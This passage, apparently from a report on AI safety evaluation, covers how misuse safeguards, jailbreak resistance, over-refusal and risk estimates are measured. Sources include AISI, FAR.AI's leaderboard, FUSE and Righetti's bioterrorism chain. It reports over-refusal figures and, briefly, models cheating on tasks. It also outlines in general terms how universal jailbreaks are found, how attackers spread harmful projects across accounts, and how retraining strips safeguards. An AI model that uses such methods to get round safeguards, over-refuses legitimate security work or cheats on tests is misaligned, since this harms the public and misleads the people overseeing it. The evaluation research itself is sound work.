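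Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, and they can block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse. Astra also has classifiers that monitor its internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to release it. Testers can measure filters alone by putting them around a helpful-only model, so that refusals don't affect the results.

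Account-level limits vary what a model will do for different accounts. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, so a test result from one kind of account may not hold for another.

Monitoring and bans work over a longer period. They matter because an attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable, then spread them across several conversations or accounts. To measure these safeguards, testers have to act out a whole campaign and see when the developer notices, rather than grade single answers.

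If testers only try the layers together, a good filter may hide weak refusals until someone finds a way past the filter. But testers can't just multiply the layers' separate failure rates to get the combined rate. Suppose refusals fail against 8.5% of attacks and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, about 0.4% of attacks get past both. If every attack that beats the filter also beats the refusals, 5% get past both, almost 12 times as many. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make it less likely that the same attacks beat both, but only a combined test can show whether this works.

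### Fixed sets of requests

The simplest test uses a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how many the model refuses. It's easy to run and repeat, so developers can use it to compare models. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that they still fail, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Rewording requests can change the result considerably. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) reworded 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks and put them into longer scenarios, while trying to keep the harm the same. Across 18 models, safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when based on each item's worst response instead of the average. Some drop was inevitable, because the worst of several scores can't be higher than their average. A human reviewer also judged that only 83% of the sampled rewrites kept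 the original harm. The worst response is still often more relevant than the average, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison may exaggerate Astra's improvement. Astra's system card describes a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote specifically to defeat GPT models, so OpenAI expected its older models to do badly on it. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 91.5% comes from this set. As a useful precaution, it got half the set's prompts from an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training.

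### What a 91.5% refusal rate means over ten attempts

If an attacker makes ten attempts, and each independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Astra would therefore answer at least once in about 59% of cases, and Sol in more than 99%. The 59% figure matches Sol's refusal rate only by coincidence.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. If Astra always answered 8.5% of the requests and never answered the rest, repeating a request would not help the attacker. For simple repetition, the true figure is therefore between 8.5% and 59%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 59%.

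Account bans lower an attacker's chance of getting an answer. If each refusal carried a 20% chance of an immediate ban, the chance of getting an answer within ten attempts would fall from 59% to about 30%. OpenAI hasn't published a figure like this for Astra, and an attacker may be able to open another account, but the example shows how much protection bans could add even if the refusal rate stays the same.

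The success rate also depends on the test prompts. OpenAI's prompts are much harder to refuse than those most users would write, so an unskilled attacker would probably succeed less than 8.5% of the time. A skilled attacker who designs prompts specifically for Astra might succeed more often. The tests also seem to leave out the filters, which would block some of the answers the model gives.

A single answer is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. At Astra's rate, someone who needs 20 different answers would get fewer than two on the first try. OpenAI also assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with a biological weapon, so it worries less about one bad answer than about persistent probing.

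### Searches by skilled testers

An attacker with a large project would want a method that works on almost any request. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls such a method a universal jailbreak. Unlike a one-off bad answer, he says, it lets a user consistently get accurate, harmful information over many interactions.

To find out how hard such a jailbreak is to develop, testers give skilled people a budget of time or money and let them search. They can then report four things:

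- **Effort:** the expert hours or money needed to find a universal jailbreak. This depends on the testers' skill and on what they already know about the model.
- **Coverage:** the share of harmful requests that the model answers once they have found it.
- **Quality:** whether the answers are specific, correct and useful. A model may appear to comply while giving advice that doesn't work.
- **Time to detection:** how long the attack runs before the developer notices and responds. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop but the developer bans the account after one, the attacker has to evade detection as well.

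AISI reported in December 2025 that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. But AISI had broken every system it tested, and protection varied greatly by subject, with jailbreaks taking about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate engineering.

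Seven hours of work would deter a casual user, but a determined attacker could finish in a day. The figure comes from specialists, and a novice might take far longer or never succeed. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, they can share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied and also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

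Developers can automate part of this work. OpenAI tests Astra with AI attackers that adapt to its replies and have a set number of attempts. Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. It did better than earlier OpenAI models, though the test again covers the model without its filters.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Most safeguard tests use different requests and attacks, which makes it hard to compare companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks on leading models from four developers, through the interfaces that customers use. It used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

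The researchers assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tried every attack on eight requests per domain and kept the attacks that worked on at least half. They tested these on another 24 requests, and then tested the attacks that passed this second round on all 72 requests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

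| Model, tested June–July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks counted as universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They also don't measure how quickly an attacker would be caught. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in all, and an ordinary customer might be banned before sending that many.

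*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result. It claims that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report counts a jailbreak as successful if it works in any one domain, and none of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 met the 75% bar in biology.

Even that zero is uncertain, because FAR.AI relied on automated graders to check whether each answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful details. When checked against human reviewers' judgments, the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the bar. In biology the graders missed about a third of successful jailbreaks, so an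 attack that worked every time could still fail. The misses can't be entirely even, since ten attacks passed in biology for the older Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI's counts are probably too low.

The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a successful jailbreak in Timm and colleagues' results means that the model gave specific, relevant instructions, which might still be wrong. They cite earlier evidence that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and newer research suggesting that this effect disappears in more capable models.

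Sol's results show why testers need to try the layers separately and together. Sol refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. The filters around the public version may have stopped attacks that the model alone would have allowed. OpenAI's prompts were also written to defeat GPT models, whereas FAR.AI didn't tailor its attacks to any one model, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

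FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily found variant of these attacks reliably produce harmful help in the five domains. Other developers already use the necessary defences, so a company that fails can't plausibly argue that the standard is impossible to meet. Passing shows only that a model resists a set of common attacks.

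The case for a common standard is that attackers refused by one company's model can try a competitor's, so the most easily broken model may matter more than the average one. That model also has to be capable enough to help them, so weak refusals are most worrying in a model with dangerous capabilities, as in the four combinations set out by Bowen and colleagues. The leaderboard doesn't measure those capabilities.

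### What these tests can't rule out

Testing with safeguards on gives only a lower bound on what an adversary could obtain. Testers report the attacks they found, and someone with more time or a new idea may find a better one. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so hundreds of thousands of working combinations could remain if its sample was representative.

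FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. These attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so the omission matters most for Sol and Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts did. FAR.AI's tests may have missed it, or OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests.

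These results, including Astra's refusal rate and the $14,000 estimate for Sol, don't apply if a model's weights (its parameters) are stolen or published, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without any of the four layers. Developers who let customers retrain a hosted model also need a separate test for that.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on every test described so far, so testers also send harmless requests and count wrongful refusals against the model. OpenAI reports both kinds of result for biology, measured with the filters off.

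| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful: handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: not wrongly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Between Sol and Astra, unsafe responses to the most harmful requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI claims that Astra improved on both measures across its general safety tests, but in biology it became safer but somewhat less helpful.

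Whether this was a good trade depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. If users sent 10,000 harmless biology requests for every severely harmful one, these rates would mean about 2,000 extra wrongful refusals for each unsafe response prevented. That could be worthwhile if the response might help someone start an epidemic. The real numbers will differ because OpenAI's test requests aren't a random sample of what people ask.

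Over-refusal is a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same help as attackers. Red-teaming is part of legitimate security work, but Astra completed only 7.4% of OpenAI's red-teaming tasks with standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue raised this to 76.9%, though Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

Trusted access makes safeguards less of a hindrance to defenders, but it gives attackers a reason to steal a defender's account. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model for Astra. Testers should therefore repeat their attacks from a trusted account, where the safeguards block much less.

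## Turning results into a measure of danger

By the end of testing, a developer may have a success rate from a cyber range, a score from a question set and a refusal rate. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs something closer to an estimate of danger, and researchers have proposed several ways to derive one from such results.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Use | How it misleads |
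|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | successes ÷ runs | Share of runs | Shows how reliably a model does one task | A few runs on one target look more conclusive than they are |
| Time horizon | Task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success | Hours of skilled human work | Compares models of very different strength | Long tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and the estimate breaks down beyond the longest tasks |
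| Effective dangerous capability | accuracy × compliance | None; runs from 0 to 1 | Shows how much the safeguards hold back | Ignorance and refusal can give the same low number |
| Capability profile | Knowledge, defence, and how often and how harmfully a model complies | A different unit for each entry | Shows where a misuse attempt would fail | Someone still has to weigh the entries against one another |
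| Expected harm | attackers × attempts × chance of success × damage | Deaths or dollars a year | Compares the world with and without the model | One guess can outweigh all the measurements |

### How certain a success rate is

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but its true success rate there could be below 100%. To find the lowest rate that fits the result, a tester can ask which rate *L* would produce 12 successes in a row only 2.5% of the time:

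L¹² = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.74

The true rate could therefore be as low as 74%. The same reasoning works for failures. If a model fails all ten of its runs, the highest rate *U* that fits is given by

(1 − U)¹⁰ = 0.025, so U ≈ 0.31

A model that never succeeded in testing could still succeed almost one time in three.

The 2.5% comes from the usual 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. A tester who cares about only one end can use 5%, which gives 78% and 26% instead. Either choice is legitimate, but testers should choose before they see the results and publish their choice with the results.

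Results in the middle of the range are even less certain. On The Last Ones, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and a later version finished 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their completion rates are 7–65% and 26–88%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Ruling out a small chance of success takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would come to about $50,000. A large developer could easily afford this, but a 1% success rate might still be worrying if an attacker could try the same attack on thousands of companies.

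These intervals account only for luck between runs. Twelve runs on Zero Energy are all attempts on the same network, with the same router error, so they are weak evidence about any other network. To estimate how a model would do against companies in general, testers need more networks, because extra runs on the same one won't help much.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts different tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success:

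log-odds of success = β × log₂(H ÷ t)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the horizon. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When *t* equals *H*, the log-odds are zero and the odds are even, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon is measured in hours of human work, regardless of how long the model takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, but that doesn't mean its horizon is 15.4 hours.

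Time horizons are useful for tracking progress over several years, since tasks that challenge today's models would have been far too hard for those of 2023. They are much less useful as a measure of danger. If *β* were 0.6 (an invented value), a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about three hours or less, so the 16-hour figure might overstate its usefulness to someone who needed reliable work. But the model would also complete about 23% of 64-hour tasks, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

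A task's length also has little to do with how much harm it could cause. An accounting program that takes a person 40 hours to write is harmless, while a much shorter task could do serious damage. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a long time horizon is poor evidence that a model could help someone in a biology laboratory.

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most tasks in the suite, so testers have to extrapolate the curve beyond the data.

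With the same invented slope, a model that passed 7 of 10 eight-hour tasks would have a horizon of about 21 hours, and one that passed 8 would have a horizon of about 40 hours, so a single task would almost double the estimate. METR's figures can also depend on how it scores runs in which the model cheated. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make because a skilled person may need several days to complete each one.

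### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

A time horizon also leaves out safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine knowledge and refusals in one number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, the public set of multiple-choice questions. Compliance is the share of 1,111 harmful open-ended requests that the model answers. These requests are about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when someone removes the safeguards.

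Dombrowski and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and count the most likely letter as its answer. This gives them an answer even when the model would have refused the question, so refusals don't lower the accuracy score.

In a hypothetical example, a model has an accuracy of 0.8 and complies with 5% of harmful requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. After someone removes its safeguards, it complies with 98%, and the product rises to 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.78. Its accuracy hasn't changed, so the safety gap of 0.74 comes entirely from the increase in compliance.

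The real results follow much the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, before and after removing their safeguards by several methods. These are the biology results for one method, a small amount of retraining. The products were calculated from the published accuracy and compliance. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

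| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 |
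| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.32 → 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.16 → 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.77 |

Accuracy hardly changed except in the smallest Qwen model, so the safeguards had mostly suppressed the models' knowledge without removing it. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get bigger, but caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule. The trend broadly holds in both families, though not at every increase in size. Part of the trend in the Qwen family arises because the two smallest models already complied with about three-quarters of harmful requests, so they had few safeguards to lose.

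The Qwen results also show that a developer can underestimate the danger of an open-weight model by testing it only with its safeguards on. Under those conditions, the 72B model looks much safer than the 1.5B model, scoring 0.18 against 0.50, even though it knows more. It scores 0.77 once the safeguards are removed.

The formula overstates the danger of weak models. A model that guessed every WMDP answer and complied with every harmful request would score about 0.25, far above the 0.03 of Llama 405B with its safeguards on. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.38, which shouldn't be taken to mean that it could give serious help with weapons. Correcting its accuracy for guessing would lower the score to about 0.26, which still looks too high.

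Multiplying also assumes that the model is as accurate on harmful requests as on harmless multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and may overestimate the danger if models are less accurate on harmful requests. They would prefer a benchmark of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they know of none.

The formula can also miss damage to the model. Retraining left Llama 8B's accuracy at 0.73, but the quality of its written answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Another method of removing the safeguards left quality at 0.92 and raised compliance to 0.98, so a tester who tried only retraining would have underestimated what an attacker could get from the model.

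Multiplying accuracy by compliance can also give two different models the same low score. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 and 5% compliance scores 0.04, and so does a model that guesses at random (an accuracy of 0.25) with 16% compliance, but only the first would be dangerous if someone stole it.

### Measuring knowledge, defence and harm separately

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who has a general scientific education but no specialist knowledge, and who can reach the model only through its public interface. This attacker needs a model that has dangerous knowledge, complies under pressure, and then writes something useful. They treat these three requirements separately.

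Knowledge comes from 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. FUSE scores them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes the difficulty of each question into account. The chance of a correct answer is

0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing right. Ability and difficulty are both in logits, the unit of log-odds. Only 304 of the questions are specific to hazards, and the rest are mostly ordinary science.

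To measure defence, an automated attacker pressures the model over five rounds in each of 298 scenarios. An AI judge scores each conversation from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. To measure harm, FUSE gives the model 200 open-ended questions and records the share that get no compliant answer. The judge then scores the severity of the compliant answers from 0 to 100, where higher is more dangerous.

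Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. Six of them illustrate the spread.

| Model | Questions right | Defence | No compliant answer | Severity of compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2% | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
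| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.1% | 99.6 | 23.0% | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 answers 82% of the harm questions despite its almost perfect defence because 150 of the 200 questions come from benchmarks on laboratory safety and protocols. A sensible model would answer many of those questions, so the severity scores are a rather weak guide to how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

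The three measures are only loosely related across the twelve models. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity. None of these is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But twelve models are too few to establish that the links are weak. The interval for knowledge and defence runs from 0.02 to 0.88.

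In one example from Jin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 have almost identical knowledge scores, but Opus 4 scores about 30 points higher on defence. Much of that lead disappears on closer inspection, because Opus 4 often returned nothing.

### Silence and refusal

The three Claude Opus models in the study returned empty replies in 68–79% of the turns in the defence test. Jin and colleagues think a filter outside the model dropped these replies. FUSE counts an empty reply as a successful refusal, which is reasonable when testing the product but not when testing the model. Without the scenarios in which Opus 4 never replied, its defence score falls from 89.9 to 72.8, and its lead over DeepSeek V3 shrinks to about 13 points.

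For Claude Opus 4.5, the scores depend even more on how one counts silence. Its defence score is 99.6 if every silence counts as a refusal and 28.8 if every completely silent scenario counts as a failure. It replied in every round of only 37 scenarios, and scored 98.8 on those. This suggests the model itself is good at refusing, though the filter may have let through the easier cases.

The same problem affects the harm results. Jin and colleagues multiply how often a model complies by how severe its answers are. They call the result expected harm, but it is measured in judge's points per question, not deaths or dollars. Opus 4.5 has the lowest expected harm of the twelve models, 58, if missing answers count as safe. If only written refusals count as safe, and the missing answers would have been as severe as the others, the figure rises to 73, above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 70.

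The lower figure is more relevant to the hosted product, and the higher one to a stolen copy without the filter. The higher figure may be too high, though, because the model might have refused some of those questions itself.

### Judges that score higher than experts

FUSE's judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. To check it, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers. On average, the judge scored defence 23.8 points higher than the specialists did, which made models look safer than the specialists thought they were. It also scored harm 18.4 points higher, which made models look more dangerous.

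The judge's errors also vary with the conversation, so subtracting 23.8 from every score wouldn't correct them. The judge was most lenient on conversations that most of the experts called unsafe, where mistakes matter most. Its defence scores for those conversations were typically 46 points too high.

Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, and its rankings agree fairly well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm). Even the severity ranking is unreliable, however, because the judge's bias towards OpenAI's GPT models could easily reorder it. All twelve models fall within 8.6 points of one another on severity, and the judge scored the GPT models' answers 7.9 points higher than five other AI judges did. For the other families, the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points.

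### The case against a single number

Jin and colleagues decline to combine their measures into one score because the units don't match. Knowledge is measured in logits, defence and severity in points given by a judge, and non-compliance as a percentage. Higher scores are worse for knowledge and severity but better for defence and non-compliance. Adding them up would require choosing how many points of defence offset one logit of knowledge, and the data provide no basis for that choice.

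Even the combined harm figure can obscure important differences. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V4 Pro have nearly the same expected harm, 69.6 and 69.0, but GPT-3.5 answered every question with milder content, while V4 Pro withheld about a tenth of its answers and wrote more severe content in the rest. The average also counts two 40-point answers the same as one 80-point answer. The 80-point answer is probably more useful to an attacker, since one nearly complete protocol may be enough and two incomplete ones may be useless.

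Even without a combined score, a developer still has to weigh the measures when deciding whether to release the model. The right weights depend on the kind of release, since a filter that matters a great deal for online access offers no protection once the parameters are public. A fixed overall score would apply the same weights to every release.

### From scores to expected harm

Risk models avoid arbitrary weights by asking what each result would change in the world. For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use four factors:

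expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises these figures to 150 groups, 20 attempts, 4% and $1.5 million, the expected harm becomes $180 million a year. The total rises ninefold, although no factor more than doubles. A test that measured only the chance of success would show a twofold increase.

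Murray and colleagues, several of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built nine models of this type, from ransomware to attacks on infrastructure. They used threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for attacks without AI. They then estimated how the factors would change with an AI model that had a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. For the rest, language models made the estimates instead of experts. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them together to get a range for the total.

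In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase. The experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and damage than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The simulated experts mostly gave lower estimates than the human experts, and their ranges were narrower. They are cheaper than human experts, but substituting them is risky because their narrower ranges may understate the real uncertainty.

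An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), illustrates the size of one such change. Experts put one probability in a risk model at 25% without a language model and 30–35% with the language models of the time. If only that probability changed, expected harm would rise by 20–40%.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they think the numbers are worth publishing because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. This seems right, but the method also depends on benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered. Once a model scores 100%, any better model gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

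### One chain, with and without AI

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through a chain for one narrow danger, an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. The "with AI" column describes a hypothetical future system that passes two tests. In a trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges the attack plans it helps people write satisfactory. Neither column accounts for new safeguards.

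| Link in the chain | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs who could do so | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone who could do so in practice, allowing for those who would be caught or stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Capable science graduates who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
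| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Chance per year of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The totals come from simulations, so they don't equal the product of the rounded numbers above them. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, but the total shown is 2,000.

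Six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate without AI was also 2,000 expected deaths a year, and with AI it was 8,000. The agreement is encouraging, but people tend to stay close to estimates they have just read.

The number of deaths per epidemic is by far the most uncertain of the links with published ranges in the table, with a 100-fold range compared with fourfold for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. At a 0.15% chance of an epidemic per year, a death toll of 100,000 would mean 150 expected deaths a year, and a toll of 10 million would mean 15,000. In Righetti's estimates, AI raises expected deaths sevenfold, which is much smaller than the 100-fold range in deaths per epidemic.

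When independent factors are multiplied, their combined uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared uncertainties. The 100-fold and fourfold ranges together give a range of about 120-fold. If researchers found out exactly how often attacks become epidemics, the combined range would shrink only to 100-fold. Similarly, better capability tests could make the 11% figure much more precise and still leave the total almost as uncertain as before.

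The number of people who would be motivated to try is another weak part of the estimate. Righetti rates the evidence for it as low and notes that experts disagree. If the true number were ten times higher than assumed, every total would be ten times higher too, and no test of an AI model could reveal the mistake.

The uncertainty matters less for comparisons, because deaths per epidemic are the same with and without AI and cancel out in the ratio of the two totals. A developer can therefore be more confident about how much a model multiplies the risk than about whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Righetti also attempts the harder question of tolerability, valuing the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year and arguing that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But an expected 14,000 deaths a year means a roughly 1% chance of a disaster each year and no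 deaths in the other 99% of years. Whether to treat that average like a certain loss is a value judgement.

The chain does make laboratory trials easier to interpret. The Active Site trial found no significant effect, but its result was compatible with models raising the completion rate for the core tasks from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. That increase of just over 10 percentage points is about the size of Righetti's threshold. The tasks and participants were different, so this isn't a direct test, but the trial couldn't quite rule out the increase on which Righetti's estimate depends.

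*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) handles this kind of uncertainty with a method adapted from nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers in those fields trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently a part fails, but AI has few such records, and a model may fail in ways nobody has listed. Assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving precise probabilities, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

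Bands discourage people from reading too much into a number like 14,000, but they can separate similar estimates. With bands of 1,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 100,000, Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths and the reviewers' estimate of 8,000 would fall in different bands. Righetti's 90% interval with AI, from 1,200 to 305,000, would span three bands.

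## Checking that a low or high score can be trusted

Success in a test is stronger evidence than failure, because a failure may come from a poor scaffold, a small budget or a refusal scored as a wrong answer. But a success counts only if the model did the task as the tester intended.

One of Astra's biology scores was low largely because the model refused to answer some questions. OpenAI asked it 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how involved in creating biological threats. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably in between, but a developer checking whether a model is below a threshold should use the higher score. The 90% figure is a maximum only for those questions under those test conditions.

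### Can a test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of this kind can never establish the upper limit of what a model could do. A test records what a model does under particular conditions, and testers have no principled way to know whether those conditions produce its best performance. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of using the model might let it succeed at a task it had failed.

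In Barnett and Thiergart's main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn while it works. One that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills during the task itself.

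Testers have four main replies.

**Comparison with weaker models.** If an older model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable, the new one is probably safe too. METR reasoned this way about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. It then estimated the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. Comparisons cancel out some errors, because a poor scaffold probably holds back both models. They don't help if the new model would gain much more from a better scaffold than the old model would.

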